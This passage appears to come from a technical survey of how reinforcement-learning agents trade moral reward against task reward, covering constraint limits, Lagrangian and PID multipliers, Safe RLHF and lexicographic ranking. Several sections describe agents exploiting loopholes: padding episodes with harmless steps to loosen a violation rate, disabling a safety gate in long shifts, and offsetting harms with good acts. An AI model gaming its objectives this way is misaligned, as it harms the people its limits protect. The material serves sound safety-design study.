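An option that nobody would choose can have the same effect. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the other. The agent never took it, but adding it made doing nothing more common, because it increased the utilitarian variance most. In the version with X up to 10, an agent with equal credences would divert the trolley only if there were about 32 people on the track. A moral reward normalised over all available actions has the same weakness. If a delivery robot could also start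 a fire, each push would count for much less. Measuring the variance only over actions the agent takes might help, but Ecoffet and Lehman leave this for future work.

The variance also depends on the policy, which in turn depends on the variance. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example in which each of two choices leads to variances that favour the other, so the agent switches between them forever. They think a policy that chooses at random could converge, but did not test one.

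Their other method, Nash voting, avoids measuring variance. Each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode, and a separate learning agent casts them for or against actions at each step. The credences scale the votes, and the action with the highest total wins. The doomsday action did not affect the result. But when an episode has only one decision, each theory uses all its votes on it, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether X is 2 or 10. Nash voting also missed a compromise that variance voting found, in which the agent diverts the trolley onto two people instead of pushing a man in front of it or doing nothing. Training was often unstable. The results come from single runs on small grids, and for unstable cases Ecoffet and Lehman showed the plot they judged most representative.

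Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that proportional say could also be easier to set than weights in other problems with several rewards. It fits a choice between moral theories because a credence has a meaning outside the environment. A designer can be 60% confident in a theory whatever the building. A credence doesn't apply to a task such as delivering a parcel, so a task reward's share of the say is just another weight to choose. They also mention asking people to score outcomes on one common scale instead of normalising. This would keep the difference between a stumble and a broken hip, but someone would have to judge how much worse the broken hip is.

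## Setting a limit on violations instead of a weight

The owner of the delivery robot may have no idea how many seconds of delay should outweigh one push, but may be quite sure that more than one push a month is unacceptable. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from a statement of the second kind. The agent has to

maximise T, subject to C ≤ d

where T is the expected task return, C is the expected amount of violation and d is the constraint limit. "Expected" means on average over many episodes. The designer sets d, and training has to find a penalty that keeps the agent within it.

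The usual way to find the penalty is the Lagrangian method, which Tessler and colleagues used for the adaptive penalty in their comparison of six simulated robots. It is a loop:

1. Train the agent for a while on task reward − λ × cost. The cost is the moral reward with its sign reversed, and λ is the multiplier, which can start at 0.
2. Measure the average cost C over recent episodes.
3. Change the multiplier to λ + η × (C − d), or to 0 if the result is negative. Here η is a small step size.
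4. Return to step 1 with the new multiplier.

In step 1, the agent trains on a weighted sum, with the multiplier λ in place of the fixed weight w. The analysis of break-even weights still applies, but training now adjusts λ until the agent's violations meet the limit. λ has to change more slowly than the policy, so that each measurement reflects how the agent behaves under the current penalty.

### The civility game with a limit

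Suppose the designer of the civility game requires a moral return of at least 0.12. The Regimented and Ethical policies both meet this requirement, and the Regimented policy has the higher task return, 1.43 against 0.59. Any multiplier between 5.2 and 7 makes the agent choose the Regimented policy.

If all task rewards grow tenfold, the Regimented policy still has a moral return of 0.12 and still earns the most task reward of the policies that meet the requirement. The multiplier must now be between 52 and 70, and the loop raises it to that range automatically. A fixed weight of 6 would select the Regimented policy only in the original game.

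Larger task rewards make training take longer under Tessler and colleagues' method. They describe it as invariant to the scale of the reward, which is true only of the final policy. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 0.1 and the agent finds the best policy in every round. The Unethical policy falls 0.62 short of the required moral return, so the multiplier rises by 0.062 a round and passes 5.2 after about 84 rounds. With tenfold task rewards it has to pass 52, which takes about 840 rounds, and the agent keeps hitting people throughout. A designer who stops after 200 rounds, because that was enough in the small game, gets an agent that breaks the limit.

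Tessler and colleagues also prove that the loop settles on a policy within the limit if the agent can always get within the limit just by reducing violations. This condition is easy to satisfy for motor effort, since a robot that doesn't move uses none. But Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) say in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* that the Lagrangian method offers neither theoretical nor empirical guarantees that the limits hold. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the proof is about where training eventually settles if its assumptions hold, while a designer has to stop a real run at some point and use the policy the agent has by then.

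### Overshoot

The multiplier tends to overshoot. It keeps rising as long as violations exceed the limit, so it peaks just when they have come back down to it. The agent then becomes more cautious than it needs to be, the multiplier falls, and the violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that engineers know this pattern from badly tuned integral controllers, which respond only to the accumulated error. They use the standard remedy, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

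λ = K_P × excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost

The excess is C − d. The first term responds to current violations and drops as soon as they do. The second is the ordinary multiplier. The third responds when violations are rising, before the total has built up. On a simulated robot task with d set to 200, violations under the ordinary method swung above and below the limit throughout training, and the PID version greatly reduced the swings.

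This matters most for a robot that learns among real people, because any push during training happens to a real person. In a simulator, only the final policy counts, but if the multiplier is still swinging when training stops, that policy may come from either half of the swing. Someone also has to set the three K factors. Stooke and colleagues add a separate technique that makes this tuning independent of the relative scales of reward and cost, which suggests that a PID controller alone does not achieve this.

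### Limits that no fixed multiplier can meet

Suppose the designer of the civility game requires only a moral return of at least 0. The agent does best by following the Regimented policy in 81% of episodes and the Unethical one in 19%, for an average task return of 2.06. As in the example by Massiani and colleagues, no fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture, because the agent prefers one policy when the penalty is below about 5.2 and the other when it is just above. The training loop would keep moving the multiplier back and forth across 5.2. The average moral return over training would meet the requirement, but the policy in use when training stopped might not.

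*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler case. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites, and as much time as possible at a base between them. It can move from one site to the other only through the base. A policy that chooses at random between the two moves available in each place spends a third of its time in each, the best possible result.

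Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step at the base and λ points for each step at a site. If λ is above 1, it goes to a site and stays there. If λ is below 1, it returns to the base every other step, so it spends half of its time at the two sites combined instead of two thirds. At exactly 1, every policy scores the same. Giving the sites different weights only makes the agent prefer one of them.

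Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of place and multipliers. After training, the multipliers keep changing. If the agent has spent too little time at one site, that site's multiplier rises, and the agent goes there. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement, as long as some policy meets them all by some margin. The task return comes close to the best possible, and a smaller step size narrows the gap.

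This method has two drawbacks for moral limits. Someone has to keep counting violations after the robot is in use, and the multiplier rises only after violations have happened. A delivery robot that has pushed nobody for weeks has a low multiplier, so it pushes the next person in its way. If the limit is a real allowance, the designer has asked for this behavior, but it is a strange way to treat the person who gets pushed.

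### One method, several target speeds

In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) tested whether a fixed penalty works when the task becomes more demanding. They simulated a four-legged robot on rough ground and reversed the usual problem by requiring the robot to reach a minimum speed while using as little power as possible. One agent learned to walk at any target speed from 0 to 0.5 metres per second. They compared it with agents that had fixed penalties on power and earned no extra reward for exceeding the target. The table shows how far the average speed was above or below the target.

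| Target speed | Penalty 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | Learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

At the highest penalty, the robot stood still at every target speed. The best fixed penalty was 0.001 for low targets, 0.0003 for a target of 0.5 and 0.0001 for 0.6. With the learned multiplier, the robot never missed the target by more than 0.05, and it usually needed less power. At a target of 0.3, it used 188 watts, compared with 315 at the best fixed penalty.

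The case against fixed penalties is a little weaker than it sounds, because a penalty of 0.001 worked well for targets up to 0.3. The same penalty was too high at a target of 0.5, which is the more worrying kind of failure for a designer who tunes the penalty on an easy version of the task.

In an earlier run with a target of 0.5, a single learned multiplier made the robot swing between walking too slowly and too fast during training. For this test, Bohez and colleagues therefore had a neural network give each state its own multiplier, and the robot kept much closer to the target. The limit then applies in each state rather than to the average speed, which a robot could meet by alternating between running and standing.

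### A learned multiplier in moral text games

Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, applied the Lagrangian method to Jiminy Cricket, the set of text adventures with labels for right and wrong. They object that the artificial conscience of Hendrycks and colleagues penalises each command without regard to its consequences. Such a penalty discourages a driver from breaking a traffic rule, for example, even when this is necessary to avoid an accident. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to predict how much wrongdoing would follow from each command, and multiplied its prediction by λ.

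The method counted violations directly from the games' human labels, so classifier errors could not affect the count. But it reduced the labels' three degrees of severity to a yes or no. In *Zork 1*, dropping a bird's nest out of a tree is a harm of the lowest degree, yet it counted as much as a murder.

Each agent trained for up to 15,000 steps in eight parallel copies of a game, with three random seeds and a starting multiplier of 5 or 10. The limited agents behaved much less immorally than an agent without a limit. In *Zork 1* and *Witness*, the unlimited agent could get further in the game, but in *Suspect* the limited agent scored just as well. Raising the starting multiplier from 5 to 10 made less difference than raising a fixed penalty by the same amount. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a learned multiplier depends less on the designer's choice.

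However, the multiplier may hardly have changed during training. Its step size was 0.0001, so with one update per training step, each point of difference between the predicted wrongdoing and the limit could move it by only 1.5 over the whole run. If that difference averaged one point, a multiplier that started at 10 finished between 8.5 and 11.5. The improvement may then have come mostly from predicting later wrongs. The agents with a fixed penalty also used a different learning algorithm, which could explain part of the improvement.

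Li and colleagues also tried adjusting the step size automatically during training. In *Witness*, this reduced wrongdoing from both starting values of the multiplier, but in *Moonmist* it worked well only when the multiplier started at 10. They conclude that the right adjustment speed depends on the game. The experiments vary the starting multiplier but not the limit, so they don't show whether a limit chosen for one game would suit another.

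### Limits as rates

Choosing a limit can take as much trial and error as choosing a weight. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) mentions a study of simulated robots whose researchers first had to train an agent without limits to find out which costs were typical. Roy and colleagues avoid this by giving every step a cost of 1 if the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The limit is then the share of steps in which the behaviour may occur, and a designer can set it to 1%, for example, without knowing anything about the reward.

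They first showed that weights did badly at the same job. A character in a small video-game arena had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. When the marker was the only requirement, all seven weights met it and many also gave good task performance. When the lava requirement was added, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. Seven values per weight is a coarse grid, so a good combination may lie between the values they tried, but a designer with three moral concerns would have a hard time finding it.

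When the multipliers were learned and the limits were stated as rates, agents in the arena could meet up to five requirements and still reach the goal. Roy and colleagues then trained an agent on a much larger map with buildings, uneven ground and jump pads, where it met four such requirements and reached the goal. Training took up to 50 million steps, compared with 10 million for five requirements in the arena. The result is direct evidence that the approach can work in a larger world, although the agent had to learn its multipliers again and none of the requirements concerned harm to anyone.

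A limit on the rate of violations is easier to carry over to longer episodes than a limit on the total. If the delivery robot is allowed one push per shift, it can push someone in 5% of corridors when the shift has 20 corridors, but in only 0.5% when it has 200. The designer may not have intended to make the rule ten times stricter. A limit of 5% of corridors is equally strict for both shifts.

A rate limit has the opposite fault for a single act with lasting effects, because it becomes looser as the episode gets longer. If the warehouse robot may commit a violation in at most 1% of its steps, the limit forbids disabling the safety gate in a 50-step test, where that one act takes up 2% of the steps. In a 1,000-step shift the act takes up 0.1%, so the robot is allowed to do it, and also gains far more from it. The designer can prevent this by counting every step in which the gate is off, but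 has to think of that in advance. An agent can also loosen a rate limit by adding harmless steps, so a robot that has used up its allowance can drive around an empty corridor until it may push again.

### Limits the agent cannot meet

A new environment may make an old limit impossible to meet. In the civility game, no policy has a moral return above 0.24, so a required return of 0.25 would make the multiplier rise forever. Roy and colleagues tested an impossible limit by requiring an agent never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing until learning broke down completely. They then scaled the multipliers and the weight on the main reward to add up to 1, which kept training stable, although the agent still couldn't meet the limit.

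An agent that can handle limits one at a time may fail to learn its task under all of them together. When Roy and colleagues imposed all five at once, the agent obeyed them but never learned to reach the goal, because that would have meant breaking some limits during training. They solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Training went fastest when this requirement's multiplier also increased the weight of the main reward. But in an environment where the agent can't reach the goal that often without harming someone, the requirements conflict, and both multipliers rise without giving either requirement priority.

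### Moving the trained agent

In ordinary constrained training, the multiplier stops changing when training ends. If the trained agent moves to a new environment and commits more violations, nothing raises the penalty. Bohez and colleagues saw a mild form of this at a target speed of 0.6, just outside the range their robot had trained on. The robot fell slightly short of the target, and its power use jumped to 774 watts, from 361 watts at 0.5. It had learned to go faster by taking longer strides, and at the new speed its legs began to collide.

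The driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues shows a larger drop. They trained a vision-language model on real scenes, aiming for it to obey each of three rules 99% of the time. The table shows how often the version that normalised rewards before adding them obeyed the rules in test scenes.

| Rule | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No collision for which the car is at fault | 95.7% | 85.3% |
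| Stay in the drivable area | 92.8% | 83.0% |
| Drive in the right direction | 98.9% | 89.7% |

The synthetic scenes were harder for every planner, including a rule-based one with privileged information about the scene, which dropped from 98.8% to 90.6% on staying in the drivable area. But the model also missed all three targets on the real scenes, so setting a 1% limit in training does not guarantee that violations will stay within that limit on the road.

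### Limits for language models

The same method can train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from people's preferences between answers, and those preferences mix helpfulness with harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, the model can give a complete, well-organised answer or refuse, and a rater has to decide whether "better" means more helpful or less harmful.

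Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had people rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fitted a reward model to the first ranking and a cost model to the second. The raters also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and the cost model uses these marks to put the boundary between safe and unsafe answers at zero. The natural limit would be a cost of at most 0 for every answer. Dai and colleagues found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

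average cost + d ≤ 0

Here d is a safety margin that the designer sets. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new prompts that led to harmful answers. Dai and colleagues report that human judges found the final model more helpful and more harmless than the original, and that the learned multiplier balanced the two aims better than fixed weights did.

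Because the limit applies to the average cost, adding harmless prompts, such as recipe questions, can produce a more dangerous model even if the margin d stays the same. Suppose d is 1, so the average cost must be −1 or lower, and answers to harmless prompts average −5. If harmless prompts make up a fifth of the total, answers to the dangerous prompts can average 0, which is the boundary between safe and unsafe. If harmless prompts make up half, answers to the dangerous ones can average 3, which corresponds to about a 95% chance of being unsafe by the cost model's estimate.

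Later work changes different parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also take images, and updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × excess

where α is the step size. The multiplier grows faster the larger it already is. In the civility game, it would take only about a fifth more rounds to get from 1 to 52 than from 1 to 5.2, if the steps are small. This would largely solve the problem of slow training after a rise in task rewards, but if the agent can't meet the limit, the multiplier also runs away sooner. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead, which brings back the question of how large the penalty has to be.

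*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model as it is and adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer. A developer could change that trade-off for a new use without retraining, though someone would still have to decide how much cost is acceptable for that use.

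### What an average limit allows

An agent with a limit on violations will usually reach that limit if violations bring in task reward. Girgis and colleagues set a limit of 1% in their lava grid. When they normalised rewards before adding them, the multipliers adapted so that the violation rate rose towards the limit. They count this as a success because the agent used the freedom they had given it. That is reasonable for lava on a grid, but a designer who sets a 1% limit to mean "almost never" should expect a violation rate of about 1%.

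The agent can also offset bad acts with good ones. Suppose the shortcut with a task return of 10 and a moral return of −0.5 becomes available in the civility game, and the designer still requires an average moral return of 0.12. The agent's best policy is then to take the shortcut in 16% of episodes and use the bin in the other 84%. This meets the limit exactly and gives an average task return of 2.1, compared with 1.43 for the Regimented policy. But the agent now hits someone in 8% of episodes, whereas the Regimented policy hit nobody. The limit of 0.12 still worked when task rewards rose tenfold, but it doesn't prevent hits once the shortcut is available. A separate limit of zero on hits would prevent them, because using the bin could no longer offset them.

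Even a limit on hits alone, if it is above zero, lets episodes without hits offset episodes with many. A robot that may push one person per shift on average can go through 99 shifts without touching anyone and push 100 people in the next. Jiang and colleagues give the example of electric cars that must not run out of charge on the road. A fleet can stay within its average energy budget while some cars are stranded. They describe three stricter constraints, which cap the probability that an episode exceeds a set threshold, cap the average amount by which episodes exceed it, or require every episode to stay within it.

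## Ranking moral reward above task reward, with and without thresholds

An agent with a constraint limit has no reason to behave any better than the limit requires. A designer who wants the best conduct available can drop the limit and rank the two returns. Policy A then beats policy B if

M_A > M_B, or M_A = M_B and T_A > T_B

This is a lexicographic ordering. Dictionaries sort words in the same way: the second letter counts only when the first letters match.

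Multiplying every task reward by a positive number doesn't change the moral returns or the order of the task returns, so the agent makes the same choice. In the civility game, a ranked agent picks the Ethical policy because 0.24 is the highest moral return, whether the destination is worth 20 points or 20 million. It also ignores the shortcut that raised the break-even weight to 12.7. But if the agent can gain another 0.01 in moral return by sorting the garbage for recycling, it will do so however much task return it loses.

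In a single finite environment, weighting moral reward above break-even selects the same policy as ranking it above task reward. The ranking has the advantage that nobody has to recompute it for each new environment.

### Which preferences allow a ranking

Designers usually assume that one number can represent how good an outcome is. The standard justification is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. It has four axioms:

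- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.
- **Continuity:** if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

A lexicographic ordering violates continuity. Suppose the delivery robot can deliver a parcel safely, stay on its charger or break someone's leg. Continuity implies that at some risk of a broken leg, attempting the delivery is exactly as good as staying on the charger. But a robot that ranks moral reward above task reward prefers the charger at any risk above zero.

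Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, start from a result that Hausner proved in 1954. If preferences satisfy the other three axioms, an agent can still maximise expected utility, but the utility may be a list of numbers that it compares lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events by adding a memorylessness axiom, under which past events don't affect preferences about what comes next, except that some events make everything after them irrelevant. The value of a sequence is then

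value = reward of the first event + Γ × value of the rest

where the values and rewards are lists and Γ is a matrix that takes the place of the discount factor. So a ranked agent can be as consistent as an agent with a single reward. The theorem gives no reason to abandon continuity, and someone who finds the robot's attitude to small risks absurd can keep that axiom and reject the ranking.

Hausner's theorem also shows that a designer can rescale either return, or add any multiple of moral return to task return, without changing the order. Including a small penalty for harm in the task reward therefore leaves the order unchanged. Adding task return to moral return, however, can change it. If a moral classifier gives slightly higher scores to acts that finish the job, task success becomes part of the first-ranked return and can outweigh real but small harms.

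### Thresholds

A strict ranking leaves little room for the task, so Gábor and colleagues proposed a version with thresholds in 1998, which Vamplew and colleagues simplified in 2011. In thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the agent learns two values for each action, its expected moral return and its expected task return. In each state, it then

1. replaces every moral value above the threshold with the threshold itself,
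2. keeps the actions with the highest capped moral value,
3. picks the one with the highest task value.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) illustrates the effect with a taxi that is about to pick up a customer on a street where stopping is forbidden and the speed limit is 50 km/h. There is a parking space nearby.

| Action | Moral value | Task value | Moral value capped at −1 |
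|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | −1 | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 | −1 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 | −1 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | −1 | 80 | −1 |

Under Alcaraz's strict ranking, only the two legal speeds remain, and the taxi picks 50 km/h. With a threshold of −1, all four actions tie on moral value, and the taxi stops on the road.

If no action reaches the threshold, the cap has no effect and the agent gets as much moral reward as it can. This is an advantage over a constraint limit, where the multiplier grows without bound if the limit can't be met.

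A designer can also allow slack, which is a tolerance measured from the best action available. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with travel times. A requirement to arrive within 30 minutes is a threshold, while accepting a trip 20% slower than the fastest is slack.

### Agents that never arrive

Thresholded Q-learning applies a requirement about the whole episode to one action at a time, and this can go wrong in two ways.

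Vamplew and colleagues found the first problem. An action's moral value counts only future moral reward, so the agent ignores moral reward it has already received. Suppose a designer sets a threshold of −1 to allow the delivery robot one push per shift. After the first push, another push still has a value of −1, which meets the threshold, so the robot can keep pushing people, one at a time, throughout the shift.

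Tercan and Prabhu describe the second problem, which arises when the first-ranked reward comes only at a goal. Suppose a robot earns 1 moral point for reaching an injured person, the discount factor is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7. From four steps away, walking on has a value of 0.73 and waiting has a value of 0.66, so the robot walks. From three steps away, the values are 0.81 and 0.73. Both are above the threshold, so the robot chooses by task reward, and waits if that earns more. It does the same at every later time step, because the value of waiting is always calculated as if the robot will set off immediately afterwards.

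Setting the threshold at 1 doesn't help, because only the final step onto the goal reaches it, so the robot ignores its task on every earlier step. Slack also fails. In Tercan and Prabhu's maze, an agent should make a two-step detour around bad squares and then go straight to the goal. The slack must be large enough to allow the detour but small enough to prevent a wasted step next to the goal. It can meet both conditions only if the discount factor is below 0.62, and designers normally choose values close to 1.

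In a longer maze, the agent was meant to detour around the worst squares at both ends but walk through the milder ones in the middle. No single threshold or slack produced this behavior, although every detour took the same two extra steps. A fixed threshold is stricter far from the goal, so one that allows the first detour also allows all the later ones. A fixed slack is stricter near the goal, so one that allows the last detour also allows all the earlier ones. Neither number has the same effect throughout even one maze.

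Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that thresholded Q-learning can produce arbitrarily bad policies even when a policy that meets the threshold exists. They advise using the method only where small local mistakes are tolerable.

### Repairs

One repair is to add a running total to the state. Tercan and Prabhu use the example of a driver with a travel budget, whose state is the current city and the money left. At the destination, the driver earns the pleasure of the trip if the trip stayed within budget and a penalty if it didn't. This turns the ranking into an ordinary task with a single reward, for which proofs of convergence exist. If the driver also collects pleasure along the way, the designer has to either track that too, which makes the state even larger, or subtract a constant for going over budget that is bigger than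 all the pleasure a trip could bring. That constant would have to grow with the task reward, so the designer would again be setting a weight.

Tercan and Prabhu mainly propose adjusting the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their values. After each episode, the algorithm finds the most important objective still below its threshold and works out which change to the policy would improve it. If that change would harm a more important objective, the algorithm modifies the change until it no longer does. The thresholds apply to the return of the whole episode, so each state doesn't need its own threshold.

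In a small maze where avoiding bad squares ranked above saving time, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When reaching the goal ranked above avoiding bad squares, 4 of 10 did. This is an improvement on thresholded Q-learning, which fails at both kinds of task, but a method that fails this often in a small maze is not ready for larger environments. Tercan and Prabhu used a very simple learning algorithm and expect more stable ones to do better.

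### What slack guarantees

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues offer two families of algorithms. The first chooses actions by their values, keeping every action whose moral value is within a set tolerance, called the slack, of the best. They prove that it converges to the lexicographically best policy if the environment is finite, the agent keeps trying every action, and the slack is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in any state.

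Skalse and colleagues call this last condition quite strong, because a designer generally can't know the smallest difference in advance. Taken literally, no positive slack can satisfy it when two actions tie exactly on moral value, because the smallest difference is then zero. But without ties the task reward would never decide anything, so they presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference.

They also give a bound that holds for any slack. Once training has settled, the agent's moral return falls short of the best possible by at most about

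slack / (1 − γ)

The loss can exceed the slack because the agent may use the slack again at every step. At γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.01 can add up to a loss of 1, which is a whole push.

The second family adjusts the policy directly. It first maximises moral return. It then uses the Lagrangian method to maximise task return while keeping moral return no lower than the level already reached, minus a slack that shrinks during training. The agent therefore finds the constraint limit itself, which is useful for transfer because a designer who wants a robot to be as safe as possible in a new building may not know how safe that is.

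Skalse and colleagues compared three ranked agents with constrained methods, including one by Tessler and colleagues, on three tasks with ten runs each. The ranked agents minimised a cost and then maximised reward.

- **Balancing a pole on a cart that should stay in a safe region:** all three ranked agents were quite safe. One earned the most reward of the safe agents, while the other two cut costs further and earned less.
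- **Crossing a large grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten is random:** two ranked agents earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the constrained ones. The third was the safest of all and earned nothing.
- **Driving through a busy intersection:** every method had about as many collisions as a random driver, but still learned to earn more reward.

Skalse and colleagues say that the ranked agents "fail gracefully" at the intersection, because they improve the second objective when the first is too hard to learn. This is a bad way to fail when the first objective is moral, because a car that can't learn to avoid collisions should not go on to learn to reach its destination.

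### The Pac-Man study

The ranked agent in Neufeld's Pac-Man study used thresholded Q-learning. It played on a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost, where winning earned 500 points and eating the forbidden ghost earned 200. The moral reward was −1 for each forbidden action and the threshold was 0, which amounts to a strict ranking. After 9,000 training games, Neufeld tested each agent on 1,000 more. In the last two rows, a supervisor program also blocked forbidden actions during the tests.

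| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral reward | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum or ranking | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| No moral reward, with supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Weighted sum or ranking, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Ranking moral reward above task reward does not guarantee that the agent learns the best moral policy. The weighted and ranked agents, which had learned the same policy, still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. The supervisor prevented nearly all of these violations without lowering the score, so most were avoidable.

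Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment doesn't matter. Changing it from −1 to −10 multiplies every policy's moral return by ten, so the same policies still rank highest. This is enough for a strict ranking, which has no weight to recompute. But the proof doesn't apply when a threshold allows some violations. With a threshold of −1, changing the punishment from −1 to −0.1 would let Pac-Man plan to eat ten ghosts instead of one. The proof also assumes that every violation carries the same punishment, so it can't be used to determine how serious one violation is compared with another.

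The two agents no longer behaved alike when Neufeld moved to a larger maze with two ghosts, where they had to estimate values from a few features of the game. The weighted agent won 91.9% of its games and ate about one ghost every 30 games. The ranked agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not break a norm. Moving around risked a violation because Pac-Man could get trapped between two ghosts and be forced to eat one.

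### Absolute rules and rules that yield

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether any duty has this kind of priority. In his 1797 essay on a supposed right to lie, Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. An absolute rule protects people from being sacrificed whenever enough others would benefit, and a strict ranking similarly prevents an agent from giving up moral reward for any amount of task reward.

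Many people find absolute rules unacceptable when the stakes are extreme. Threshold deontology, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore defended in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), keeps the rules but allows breaking them to prevent a great enough disaster. Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If saving 1,000 lives justifies torture, it is hard to say why saving 999 doesn't. Alcaraz similarly objects that the choice of threshold in thresholded Q-learning may be somewhat arbitrary.

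Thresholded Q-learning differs from threshold deontology, despite the similar name, because its threshold applies to how good the agent's conduct is, whereas Moore's applies to how much is at stake. With a threshold of −1, a robot may push someone whether it is delivering stationery or blood for an operation. Moore's view would forbid the push for stationery and might permit it for blood. A weighted sum is closer to Moore's view, because a large enough gain outweighs the moral penalty. A designer who wants rules that give way when the stakes are high therefore still needs an exchange rate between moral and task reward, which ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

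### The problem of risk

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that absolute priority fails once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. An absolutist might permit shooting him if he means to kill them but forbids it if he is innocent, and nobody can be certain which is true. If any chance of innocence forbids shooting, no one may ever shoot in such a case.

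The absolutist could instead permit the shot when the chance of innocence is below, say, 5%. If there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, then each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 7.8%, so shooting both is forbidden.

Shakerinava and colleagues adopt the strict position as an axiom called "Safety First", which states that any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe gamble. Pac-Man behaves this way in the larger maze. The strict position probably also explains why the safest agent in Skalse and colleagues' grid earned nothing, since random moves made every trip near an unsafe square slightly risky.

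Learning adds a second source of tiny differences. Even if two actions are equally harmless, the agent's estimates of their moral values will almost never be exactly equal. Alcaraz gives the example of estimates of 0.999 and 0.998, where a strict ranking discards the second action for no good reason. If a robot has ten equally harmless routes and its errors are random, it takes the fastest one only a tenth of the time, because there are no ties for task reward to break. With a weighted sum, an error of 0.001 at a weight of 7 changes the total by only 0.007, so it rarely matters.

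One of several replies is in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), where Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argue that a rule against killing protects each person separately. On their view, if the risk to each of the two skiers is acceptable, the combined risk of 7.8% doesn't matter. This makes a limit on risk per person consistent, but it allows harm to build up across people. The robot that cuts 10,000 blind corners puts each person at almost no risk, but it will probably hit someone.

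A designer might also penalise forbidden choices instead of harmful outcomes, so that an agent that makes only permitted choices has a moral return of zero even if bad luck leads to harm. Neufeld's moral reward works this way, but it was not enough in the larger maze, because a permitted move could still lead to a position where every move was forbidden.

The most practical reply is to use slack, so that the agent treats small differences in moral value as ties. In Alcaraz's example, an agent can choose an action with a moral value of 0 and a task value of 10, one with −0.2 and 15, or one with −1 and 20. With a slack of 0.3, it chooses the middle option. But slack doesn't help the agent distinguish an estimation error of 0.001 from a real one-in-1,000 chance of hurting someone. If the slack is large enough for the agent to ignore such errors, the agent also ignores such risks, and the ranking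 is no longer absolute.

### Moving thresholds and slack to a new environment

Ranking moral return above task return requires no number, so a designer can reuse the ranking in any environment. Thresholds and slack, however, are amounts of moral return, and the same amount can mean different things in different environments.

Suppose the delivery robot that loses 0.1 moral points for each step near a person now has a moral threshold of −1 for the whole trip, without discounting. In an office where a trip has 10 crowded steps, the trip has a moral return of −1. Staying on the charger has a moral return of 0, which the threshold caps at −1, so the two options tie and the robot makes the delivery. In the hospital with 60 crowded steps, the trip's moral return is −6, so the robot stays on its charger, as it did at a weight of 5.

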